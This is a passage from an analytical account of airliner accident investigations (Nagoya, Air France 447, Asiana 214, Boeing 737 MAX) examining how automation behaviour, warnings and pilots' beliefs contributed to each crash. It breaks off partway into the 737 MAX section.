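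The commission concluded that the change would have kept the aircraft from going out of trim. According to the aircraft's manual, a pilot had to push with about 20 kilograms of force to overpower the autopilot in go-around mode, and under the new design 15 kilograms would have disconnected it. The disconnection would also have triggered a red light and a loud warning. The autopilot would have disconnected whichever explanation of the captain's belief is right, because the disconnection depended only on how hard the co-pilot pushed.

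An earlier design of the A300-600 sounded a tone when the stabiliser moved, whether or not the autopilot was on. British officials found that the tone sounded too much during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce it. Airbus removed it altogether for flight on autopilot. At Nagoya, the crew had only the position indicators and striped trim wheels on the central pedestal to show them that the stabiliser was moving, and the cockpit was dark.

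Airbus had included the override so that pilots could overpower an autopilot that was behaving abnormally. But Airbus warned in its manual that overriding the autopilot in land or go-around mode could be hazardous, and gave no criteria for when a pilot should do it. The commission thought that pilots could read this as both a recommendation and a prohibition.

One argument against letting force on the wheel disconnect the autopilot in every situation is that a pilot who leaned on the wheel during an automatic landing in fog could switch it off just before touchdown. Even the 1993 change kept an exception below 400 feet. The NTSB (1994) wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any height and in any mode. The commission also saw a danger in the exception, because a pilot who pushed the nose down in a go-around that began below 400 feet could still put the stabiliser badly out of trim.

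Regulators made the 1993 change compulsory before the commission's report came out. In August 1994 the French authority gave airlines 24 months to install it, and from November the FAA gave American operators 60 days. China Airlines had modified its aircraft by 7 September 1994.

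## Air France 447 (2009): reconstructing what the pilots saw

Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The false readings lasted about a minute at most, but the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At Nagoya, the captain had named the active mode aloud, and investigators had to work out what he expected it to do. The crew of Air France 447 never called out a mode after the autopilot disconnected, and the recorder did not store what the flying pilot's main display showed. The BEA therefore had to reconstruct what his instruments had shown before it could examine how he had understood them.

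The recorders spent 23 months on the seabed, 3,900 metres down, but investigators read both within three days of their arrival in Paris. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Time to Reflect*, reports that the BEA's systems team was soon examining hundreds of parameters. The team lacked others it needed, including the right-hand pilot's display and the position of the flight director bars.

By July 2011, the BEA had set out the sequence of events in its *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011). It found that the pilots' mainly nose-up inputs took the aircraft outside its safe limits in less than a minute, and that the controls and engines responded as they should, but it did not yet explain why the pilots made those inputs. The BEA then set up a human factors group of pilots, a cognitive scientist, a doctor and its own investigators, and its final report a year later drew heavily on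 the group's work.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, which normally supply the left-hand display, the right-hand display and a standby instrument. When ice blocks a probe, the measured pressure and the indicated speed fall, even if the aircraft hasn't slowed down.

The false speeds also changed how the flight controls worked. Normally, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the sidestick fully back. When the measured speeds dropped, the computers switched to alternate law, a backup set of rules without that protection, and from then on the pilots had only a stall warning.

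The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The co-pilot flying the plane sat on the right and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The co-pilot on the left had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the type. They expected turbulence, but nobody had mentioned the risk of losing the airspeed readings.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and warnings | Crew |
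|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the autothrust follows | The right-hand pilot says he has the controls, and moves his sidestick left and back |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again more briefly at 2:10:13 | The right-hand pilot is raising the nose |
| 2:10:16 | The aircraft is climbing | The left-hand pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed becomes valid again at 223 knots, near 37,000 feet | The left-hand pilot has told his colleague several times to descend |
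| 2:10:51 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds | The right-hand pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | The right-hand pilot continues to pull back |
| 2:11:42 | The speeds become invalid and the warning stops within seconds; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
| 2:12:02 | The thrust levers are at idle | The right-hand pilot says "I have no more displays" |
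| About 2:12:17 | The speeds become valid and the stall warning sounds again soon afterwards | The right-hand pilot pushes the nose down |
| About 2:13:47 | The aircraft is near 10,000 feet | Both co-pilots move their sidesticks at once, and the right-hand pilot hands over control |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

Engineers simulated the flight up to 2:10:54, when the aircraft left the range their model covered. When they left out the pilot's inputs, the simulated aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The pilot's inputs were therefore the main cause of the climb to about 38,000 feet, which used up speed that the engines could not replace.

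Once the aircraft had stalled, the crew could learn little from its pitch. At the end of the recording, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon and the ground speed was 107 knots, but the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, roughly as fast as it was moving forward. In a stall, the angle at which the wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too large for them to produce enough lift. The displays showed the pitch but not the angle of attack. Rosenkrans quotes the BEA's Léopold Sartorius, who showed other investigators an animation of the instruments and remarked that the pitch and thrust gave little sign of a stall.

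### Rebuilding the right-hand display

The flight data recorder stored the right-hand speed only when the left-hand one became invalid, and it did not mark the change. Investigators had to work out the right-hand speed for most of the climb from other evidence.

The BEA combined the recorder's data with fault messages from the flight guidance computers and maintenance messages that the aircraft had transmitted. These showed that the right-hand probe began to freeze at about 2:10:04 and cleared at least once before clearing for good by 2:10:46. Investigators calculated what the right-hand speed display would have shown with the longest and shortest possible blockages, but could not say which was more likely. They therefore know only part of what it showed over about 43 seconds, which is almost the whole period between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning.

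The left-hand pilot then accidentally prolonged the false reading on the right-hand display. He switched that display to the third source just as the second was about to recover, apparently trying to give his colleague a valid speed. The third source stayed wrong until about 2:11:06, so the right-hand display may have been wrong for as long as 61 seconds, compared with 29 on the left.

The false speed reading also made the displayed altitude wrong, because the computers correct the measured outside air pressure for the aircraft's speed before calculating altitude. When the measured speed dropped, the right-hand display showed a sudden loss of about 330 feet, which would have given a pilot who believed it a reason to pull up.

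The flight director parameters were easy to misread. The recorder showed that flight director 2, which normally supplies the right-hand display, dropped out at 2:10:05. The flying pilot, who was using that display, kept his guidance bars until about 2:10:08, because the display shows the bars from flight director 1 when flight director 2 cannot calculate them. He lost the bars when flight director 1 dropped out too. Read alone, the flight director 2 parameter suggests that he lost them at 2:10:05.

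The computers need at least two valid sources of speed data to calculate the flight director bars. With fewer than two, the bars disappear, but they come back automatically about a second after two sources are valid again. A pilot can keep them from coming back by switching the flight directors off, which is part of the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The recorder didn't track the flight director buttons, but the bars on the two sides changed so nearly together that the BEA concluded nobody had pressed the buttons.

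| When the bars were visible | Vertical mode |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Holding the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Returning to the cruise altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Vertical speed, climbing at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Vertical speed, climbing at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Vertical speed, climbing at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Vertical speed, climbing at 1,400 feet per minute |

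At 2:10:26, the flight director bars were back in vertical speed mode and no longer guided the pilot towards the cruise altitude. Their target was about 6,000 feet per minute, close to the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. At that height, an A330 can climb that fast only by losing speed. The flight mode annunciator would have shown the new mode, but neither pilot called it out.

The BEA used the active modes and the flight data to calculate where the bars would have been on the display. For some periods it could narrow the position to a small range. While the target was 6,000 feet per minute, it could establish only one limit of that range, because it did not know the right-hand speed. The left-hand and right-hand sources agreed from 2:10:47, so the calculation is better for the minute in which the aircraft stalled.

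The reconstruction revealed two other misleading indications. An arrow beside the speed scale predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. The speed from the right-hand source jumped when its probe cleared, so the arrow showed acceleration around the start of the long stall warning, while the aircraft was losing speed. The central screen for fault messages filled with messages about the consequences of the blocked probes, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none stated that the speeds disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed, but none gave a minimum. The recorder could not show whether a pilot had cleared any messages, so investigators assumed that nobody had when they reconstructed the order in which the messages appeared.

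### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading passes a threshold, which falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. In cruise, the A330's angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below that threshold.

The frozen probes interfered with the stall warning from the start. When all three measured speeds were too low, the computers applied a slow-flight threshold of about 10 degrees, and the warning stopped. The crew heard only two brief warnings. With accurate speeds, the second would have lasted more than two seconds instead of less than half a second, and a third would have sounded at 2:10:17.

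A different rule stopped the long stall warning. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. This prevents false alarms. Soon after the captain returned, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

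After that, the alarm could encourage the wrong action. When the right-hand pilot pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell and the measured speeds rose, so the readings became valid and the warning returned. If he pulled back, the speeds dropped and the warning stopped. It came back ten times after 2:11:45. The BEA found that he had made a nose-up input on two of those occasions, beginning at about 2:12:52 and 2:13:52, and interpreted these inputs as reactions to the alarm.

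The timing fits that interpretation, but nobody mentioned the alarm, so we can't tell whether he had noticed the pattern. The rule also can't explain how the aircraft came to stall, because the warning had by then sounded for 54 seconds without a break. It does help explain the captain's difficulty, because he came in just as the alarm was stopping and then heard it start and stop with no obvious connection to the danger. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by then to recover.

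### Why the pilot kept pulling

Rosenkrans reports that Sébastien David of the BEA, who led the human factors group, told the investigators' meeting that the group had "four or five possible explanations" for the persistent nose-up inputs. The group had already rejected two physical explanations, because the right-hand seat's adjustment suited the pilot's build and because he had moved the sidestick sideways without also pulling it back in the control check before take-off.

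Startle explains the pilot's reaction in the first few seconds well. A loud alarm interrupted a quiet cruise at night, in cloud that had been worrying him, and his display showed a sudden loss of altitude. He moved the sidestick from side to side almost as far as it would go and raised the nose sharply. An A330 crew from the Brazilian airline TAM reacted similarly in 2003, after ice had blocked at least two probes. Both pilots pulled back, one of them fully, and the pitch rose by eight degrees. But they pushed forward strongly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The comparison suggests that startle can make a pilot pull back, but not that it can make him keep pulling. The BEA also thought the first reaction was fairly easy to understand, but found it much harder to understand why it persisted.

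The pilot may also have been carrying out an earlier plan to climb out of the cloud, which he had talked about repeatedly before the autopilot disconnected. But afterwards he never said he meant to climb, and when his colleague told him to descend, he agreed. If the plan influenced him, he was probably not aware of it.

In the seconds after the long stall warning began, the right-hand pilot held the nose close to the flight director bar, on average slightly above it. At times the bars called for a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the same figure as in the stall warning procedure for take-off. He may have remembered that number and thought the display confirmed it. The BEA also thought that pilots may trust the bars more when they disappear and then return, since a pilot can assume they appear only when they are valid.

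The flight director may well have helped to keep the nose up as the aircraft stalled, but it did not start the climb and cannot account for everything the pilot flying did afterwards. The trade press made a stronger claim, as in AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, which the timing does not support. The bars were missing from 2:10:08 to 2:10:17, while he was starting the climb, and the aircraft was climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute before that rate became the flight director's target. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, they first indicated nose-down, and he lowered the nose, but his colleague was telling him to descend at about the same time. The bars then indicated nose-up, and he lowered the nose less than his colleague wanted. After 2:11:40 the bars disappeared again, yet he held the sidestick back for about 30 seconds.

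The pilot may have feared that he was flying too fast, which is the only explanation directly supported by his own words. At about 2:11:42 he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and soon tried to extend the speedbrakes. He had also reduced thrust four seconds before the long warning. The arrow showing acceleration, the message giving a maximum speed and the noise of the air could all have encouraged this belief. So could the shaking known as buffet, which occurs only near a stall on the A330 but which the co-pilots' training had also associated with excessive speed.

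However, he made the remark 51 seconds into the warning, after the aircraft had stalled, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed during the climb. He may have reduced thrust earlier for other reasons, such as his colleague's request to descend. When the warning started he selected full thrust, which makes no sense as a response to excessive speed. At about 2:11:06 the speed on his display became valid again, at 185 knots, about 90 knots lower than before the probes froze. If he still feared overspeed, he had either not read that number or no longer trusted it.

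Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning or the buffet, and they may not have taken in the words "stall, stall". An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and the BEA cites research in which people under a heavy visual workload fail to notice sounds. The left-hand pilot was also trying to call the captain back.

The right-hand pilot's selection of full thrust suggests that he heard the stall alarm. Full thrust with the nose up resembled the recommended response to a stall near the ground, and he soon asked his colleague to confirm the thrust setting, as if puzzled that it had not worked. He may have applied the wrong remedy, or he may have thought the alarm was false. After the first brief warnings, the left-hand pilot had asked "What is that?", and the BEA thought he was more likely to be questioning the alarm's relevance than failing to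 recognize it. In normal law, a pilot can expect the aircraft to protect itself from a stall. The left-hand pilot read out the change to alternate law, but David said that investigators did not really know how well the two pilots had understood its consequences.

These possibilities call for different remedies. A visual stall warning might reach a pilot who had stopped hearing alarms, but a pilot who thought the alarm was false would need a reason to believe it. The BEA recommended that regulators consider an angle-of-attack display, which might help in both cases.

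In its overall account, the right-hand pilot never settled on one diagnosis. He reduced thrust and pulled up as if the aircraft were too fast, and added thrust as if it were too slow. This explanation fits the recorded actions better than any single belief does, but it is hard to disprove because it can fit almost any mixture of control inputs.

### Would another crew have done the same?

The human factors group wanted more than a plausible explanation of these two pilots' actions, so it asked whether another crew in their place would have responded the same way. The answer affects the remedy, because changing the displays and procedures for everyone might achieve little if only this crew was likely to react that way, while replacing or retraining a few pilots would leave the danger in place if many crews were.

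The group compared the flight with crews' reports and statements from seventeen similar events, and the BEA also had flight data from thirteen comparable losses of airspeed. The comparison gives different results for different parts of the flight.

The initial surprise was normal for any crew. Failing to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed was also normal, since the BEA found no sign that the other crews had applied it. Air France's French title for the procedure refers to "doubtful" airspeed, and some pilots had reasoned that it did not apply because they had no doubt that their speeds were wrong. The two co-pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator some months earlier, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed without the stream of fault messages they faced over the Atlantic.

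The BEA also judged that other crews could easily have ignored the first, brief stall warnings. Many pilots in the earlier events had noticed such a warning and thought it inconsistent with their situation. In turbulence, an A330 in alternate law can briefly trigger the warning without being in real danger, so crews could learn from experience to distrust it.

Air France 447 climbed 3,000 feet and stalled, but none of the crews in the thirteen events did. Apart from some deliberate descents, they kept their altitude within about a thousand feet. This suggests that most crews would have shared this one's confusion about the airspeed but would not have flown the same path. The comparison is limited because the BEA could study only events for which it had enough information, and those crews did not face exactly the same sequence of displays with the captain absent.

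The BEA had no comparable crew to examine for the 54-second stall warning, so it relied on what pilots had learned. The co-pilots had met stall warnings only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they knew that the alarm was coming. The BEA concluded that the design of the warning and the training of airline pilots did not reliably produce the right response. This is a sound reason to change both, but the BEA inferred it from the pilots' preparation without observing how other crews behave. Researchers would have to surprise other crews in a simulator to observe that.

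### What the BEA wanted recorders to store

The BEA had to reconstruct what the pilots saw because the flight recorders had not stored all of it. In 2011 it recommended that European and US regulators require recorders to store the position of the flight director bars, and the flight information on the right-hand display as well as the left. It also asked them to consider requiring recorders to store speed, altitude and attitude data from every source that an aircraft's systems use.

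These changes would have filled the 43-second gap and replaced the calculated bar positions with recorded ones. Investigators could then have compared the pilot's movements with the bars second by second between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36, when his inputs and his colleague's instructions are hardest to separate.

The BEA also repeated an older recommendation that ICAO require an image recorder covering the whole instrument panel, because investigators could not easily reconstruct what the crew had seen or tell whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot. Images would also have shown whether a pilot had cleared a fault message. They might have shown what the weather radar displayed before the captain left the cockpit, which investigators never found out. The BEA complained that ten years of similar recommendations had produced no real progress. It also asked for very strict confidentiality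 rules, since cockpit video was already disputed.

A second group of recommendations concerned finding the recorders. The BEA wanted the recorders' underwater beacons to transmit for 90 days instead of 30, and it wanted aircraft flying over the sea to carry an additional low-frequency beacon. It asked regulators to study having aircraft regularly transmit basic flight data, and later asked them to require aircraft to transmit data automatically when their systems detect an emergency.

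An image recorder would not have shown whether the right-hand pilot read the speed on his display after it became valid again at about 2:11:06. The BEA acknowledged that current equipment could not record how a pilot's eyes and attention move around the instruments.

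## Asiana 214 (2013): pilots who survived to say what they believed

On the morning of 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in clear weather and light wind. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilots had selected a speed of 137 knots for the landing, but the aircraft slowed to 103 knots because the autothrottle was in a mode that does not control speed. All the pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. In the three accidents described so far, the pilots died and investigators had to infer it.

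The pilot flying was a captain in training who had 9,684 flying hours but fewer than 45 on the 777, having come from the Airbus A320. The captain instructing him had 3,208 hours on the 777 but was instructing on a flight for the first time. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The radio beam that normally gives vertical guidance to the runway was out of service, so the trainee had to manage the descent without it.

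### How the autothrottle came to leave the speed alone

The trainee used a mode called flight level change, or FLCH, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilot has selected. FLCH works like the idle descent mode described earlier if that altitude is below the aircraft, but the same button starts a climb if it is above.

When the thrust levers reach idle in a FLCH descent, the autothrottle switches to HOLD. The motors that move the levers disengage, and the levers stay where they are until a pilot moves them. This is harmless while the autopilot is on, because the autopilot controls the speed with pitch. The aircraft had been descending normally in this combination of modes earlier in the approach, at 6,300 feet. But a pilot who disconnects the autopilot while the autothrottle is in HOLD has to control the speed himself.

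The aircraft was about 450 feet too high when it passed the point where the final approach begins. The trainee set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if he abandoned the landing. Less than a minute later, at about 1,600 feet, he selected FLCH to descend faster. Because the selected altitude was above the aircraft, the nose rose and the thrust levers moved forward. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Overriding the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD. The flight mode annunciator showed the change in green letters, but according to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, none of the three pilots noticed it.

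*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts the final approach based on the NTSB's accident report. Further figures come from *Automation exceptions and flight path management* by Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the accident.

| Height | Airspeed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 ft | 169 knots | The thrust levers are at idle and the autothrottle is in HOLD |
| 1,300 ft | 165 knots | The instructor says "speed", and the trainee selects 137 knots |
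| 500 ft | 137 knots | The aircraft is descending at 1,200 feet per minute, with the engines at 24% instead of about 56% |
| 219 ft | About 130 knots | The lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is well below the correct path |
| About 90 ft | 114 knots | After a low-speed warning at 120 knots, the instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 39 ft | 103 knots | The stall warning activates, and the aircraft hits the seawall about three seconds later |

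The levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds. At first the low thrust was useful, because the aircraft was too fast and too high. At 500 feet, where Asiana required pilots to check that an approach was stable, the speed was exactly right and the height nearly so. A pilot who glanced at the speed then would have seen the number he expected, although it was falling quickly. The instructor advanced the levers 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots.

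According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the autothrottle would have changed from HOLD to speed mode and held 137 knots if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew followed the habit loosely and never had both off at once.

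### Two expectations about the autothrottle

Shortly after the crash, all three pilots told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would engage and maintain the selected speed. The trainee said he had thought it was "always working". He also knew about a protective feature pilots call wake-up, which automatically engages the autothrottle if the aircraft becomes too slow. In the landing configuration, it does so after the speed has been 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. The reference speed that day was 132 knots, so the threshold was 124.

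The trainee therefore held two mistaken beliefs, according to a presentation by Cox and his NTSB colleague William Bramble that Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact*. He thought the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he had overridden it, and that even if it didn't, wake-up would prevent the speed from falling dangerously low. Wake-up was not available in HOLD. He had also made a separate mistake when he selected FLCH, apparently because he had forgotten that the altitude window was set to 3,000 feet.

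His simulator training helps explain his belief about wake-up. Robert Sumwalt, then an NTSB member, recalls in an article published by Informa Markets that instructors had demonstrated the feature and that the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" by it. But neither the demonstration nor the training slides covered the case in which wake-up does not work. The pilot had seen the feature work under one set of conditions and assumed that it worked under all of them. What he had learned on the A320 may have reinforced that assumption. Sumwalt says that pulling the nose up to regain the correct path and leaving the thrust to the automation would have worked on the Airbus.

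Boeing had documented the exception. The forum user maui (2019), in *FLCH*, quotes the note about it in the 777 manual, which lists FLCH first among the relevant conditions. Boeing's manual for the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, warned more explicitly that in certain modes the autothrottle "will not wake up even during large deviations from target speed". Boeing's training manual also advised against using FLCH after the start of the final approach, according to AINonline's *NTSB Probes Pilot's Use of Autothrottles in Asiana Crash* (2013).

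The trainee may have heard about the exception in class. One of Asiana's ground instructors had encountered it several times on his own approaches and said he had warned his students about it, including the trainee. KQED's *Asiana Pilot Was 'Very Concerned' About Landing at SFO Before Crash* reports that two pilots who took a class with the trainee also said their instructor had told them about it. If these accounts are correct, the trainee missed the warning, forgot it or failed to connect it with what he was doing at 1,500 feet.

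### Experts who had met the same behaviour

An FAA test pilot, Eugene Arnold, had been surprised in the same way while flying the 787 before regulators certified it in 2011. He had selected FLCH when a traffic alert interrupted the manoeuvre and the autothrottle went into HOLD. He noticed the speed falling, waited to see whether the autothrottle would respond, and added thrust himself when it did not. He later told the NTSB that the feature was less than desirable and that Boeing could improve it. Arnold was as mistaken about the mode as the Asiana crew, but he was watching the speed and had enough height to wait while it dropped.

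A Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News says that EASA, the European regulator, also raised the matter before the certification. EASA called the lack of wake-up in two modes an "inconsistency" and suggested changing it, warning that inconsistent automation had contributed strongly to past accidents. Boeing did not change the system, saying that regulators had already certified it and that it had caused no problems in service.

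That reply is weaker than it sounds, because Boeing never heard about some of the problems. The Asiana ground instructor had experienced the exception repeatedly, but the airline did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it. The instructor called it an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the autothrottle to behave that way. After the crash, the NTSB asked the head of training at a large airline that flew the 777 whether pilots had generally known about the behaviour. Sumwalt told FlightGlobal that the head of training replied, "I don't think it was widely known at all". Pilots who did know about it called it the "FLCH trap".

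### Speed monitoring or automation logic

Boeing told the NTSB that the aircraft and all its systems had worked as expected and "did not contribute to the accident", according to Claims Journal (2014). John Cashman, a retired Boeing test pilot, defended the design at the NTSB's public hearing in December 2013, saying that Boeing tried not to override pilots and had followed the same principles for 31 years. HOLD also lets 777 pilots adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers, whereas on older aircraft they had to disconnect the autothrottle first.

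Asiana admitted that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed but asked the NTSB to name the autothrottle as a cause of their mistakes. It also wanted an earlier low-speed warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) sets out the airline's case. Asiana and Boeing both had an interest in the NTSB's conclusion, since each faced blame for the part of the system it controlled.

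The NTSB put most of the responsibility on the crew. Its statement of probable cause cited their poorly managed descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. But the NTSB also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, had made a mode error more likely. The Associated Press' *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014) called this criticism of the system's complexity unusual.

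The case against the crew is the same whatever they believed, because the runway was in full view and the cockpit displays showed the speed, the thrust and the mode. Pilots are supposed to check even when they are sure that the autothrottle is working. Cox writes that the crew would have landed safely if they had set normal approach thrust at 500 feet. The NTSB estimated that the instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee for at least 24.

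But the belief also helps explain why they didn't check. People look less often at something they think a reliable machine is controlling, especially when they are busy. This crew was finishing a checklist, confirming the landing clearance and trying to slow a steep descent. The trainee also hadn't adjusted the trim after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling on the control column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so he was less likely to feel the few extra pounds needed as the aircraft slowed. Inadequate monitoring and misunderstood automation are therefore compatible explanations, because the misunderstanding made the monitoring worse.

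The board members accepted that wake-up, had it been available, would probably have increased the thrust about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the crash. They disagreed about whether to recommend that Boeing redesign the feature. Sumwalt wanted to, but lost the vote three to one. The NTSB did ask the FAA to require Boeing to improve its training and documentation on the autothrottle.

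Sumwalt had the stronger argument. The trainee's classmates remembered a warning about the exception, but the warning did not protect him. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD, and the captain got it wrong. Boeing's principle of leaving the pilot in charge also doesn't explain the exception well, because the autothrottle did wake up if a pilot had switched it off with the button on the levers. A pilot who had deliberately disconnected it therefore had more protection than one who had only pulled the levers back. According to Sumwalt, Boeing later changed the 777 so that the autothrottle wakes up even in HOLD.

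### What the interviews could establish

Without the interviews, investigators would have known that the thrust levers were at idle, that the autothrottle was in HOLD and that the pilots had selected 137 knots. They could have guessed that the crew expected the autothrottle to hold that speed, but a crew that knew it had control of the thrust and was too busy to add any would have left much the same data. Gregor (2013), in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*, rates four of the voice recording's five channels as excellent, but the trainee had not announced that he was selecting FLCH and none of the pilots mentioned HOLD, so the recording would not have shown which explanation was right.

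There are good reasons to trust the central claim. The pilots made it early, and Mendoza and Lowy (2013), in *NTSB*, reported within three days of the crash that the crew had relied on automation for speed. When the instructor said "It's low", the trainee raised the nose but did not touch the thrust, which fits the claim. Investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots they interviewed, and experiments have found gaps in airline pilots' knowledge of automation modes. The agreement among the three men in the cockpit is weaker evidence on its own, since people who have been through the same accident may influence one another's accounts.

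None of the three pilots could remember where the thrust levers were or how much power the engines were producing during the last minutes of the approach, the period that mattered most. They may never have looked, or the shock of the crash may have made them forget. The trainee also insisted that a bright light outside had briefly blinded him, but he could not identify its source or explain exactly how it had affected him, and the instructor said he never saw it.

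When investigators asked whether he had been wearing sunglasses, the trainee said he hadn't, because wearing them in front of his instructor would have been impolite. In a conversation captured by the voice recorder 39 minutes before the crash, the instructor asked him why he didn't wear sunglasses and said that he took his own off for approaches. The trainee replied that he took his off too, to help him focus. This differs from the reason he gave investigators, but he may have been politely agreeing with a senior colleague, which would fit his later explanation. The recording, which the NTSB translated from Korean, doesn't show which reason was true.

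Stress affected the flight and may have affected the interviews. The trainee said he had been "very concerned" about landing without the radio beam and afraid of failing a training flight. He also said he was not very confident in his knowledge of the autopilot and autothrottle. These admissions reflected badly on him, which makes them more believable. His claim that he had trusted the autothrottle is harder to judge. It revealed a gap in his knowledge, but it also shifted some of the blame from him, for not watching his speed, to a system that had not behaved as he expected. GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014) reports that Asiana used the same belief in its defence, arguing that the pilots had "reasonably believed" the autothrottle would keep them fast enough.

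The pilots' accounts are less reliable about why they acted as they did. The trainee said he had not abandoned the landing himself because, in Korean culture, the more senior person makes that decision. Bramble and Cox found that each pilot had thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around, and suggested that inconsistent company policies might be the reason. The trainee could report that he had felt unable to act, but investigators had to read the airline's rules to find out whether they had contributed.

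## Boeing 737 MAX (2018–2019): assumed and actual pilot responses

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit farmland near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both aircraft, a false reading from one sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to trim the nose down repeatedly. The evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, on flight 043, and landed safely.

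At San Francisco, the pilots were wrong about what the autothrottle would do. The Lion Air pilots had little chance to form any belief about MCAS, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it. Boeing had certified the system on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a false activation, but the pilots on these flights did not respond as Boeing expected.

### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

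The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that these engines tended to pitch the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.

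MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. The aircraft has a sensor on each side and two flight control computers, each of which reads the sensor on its own side. Only one computer is in charge on a given flight, and the two take turns, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's safety investigator. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS only when the left computer was in charge.

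Other systems used the same reading, so a false high value also activated the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings too, and the displays showed alerts because both differed from the first officer's. None of these warnings indicated that MCAS was moving the stabiliser.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still read too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. According to KNKT, this design was based on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim. If a pilot brought it only partway back, the next activation started with the nose already trimmed too far down.

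Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On a 737, this normally cuts off any electric trim that is pushing the nose down, but Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. The remaining way to stop MCAS was to move two cutout switches between the pilots. These disconnected the stabiliser's motor from both the automation and the pilots' trim switches, so the crew then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

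### One fault on three flights

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much higher the left sensor read | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° at first |
| Captain's stick shaker | On throughout the flight | On for most of the flight | On until near the end |
| Other alerts | Airspeed and altitude disagreement, control feel pressure | The same, with low-speed, bank-angle and overspeed warnings | Airspeed and altitude disagreement, master caution, ground proximity, overspeed |
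| Automatic nose-down trim | Several activations | At least 26 after the flaps came up | Four commands, three of which moved the stabiliser |
| Pilots' electric trim | Countered the activations | At least 34 nose-up inputs, too short at the end | Countered the first activation only in part and left the aircraft out of trim |
| Cutout switches | Cutout, normal, then cutout until landing | No sign that anyone used them | Probably cutout for about two and a half minutes, then normal |

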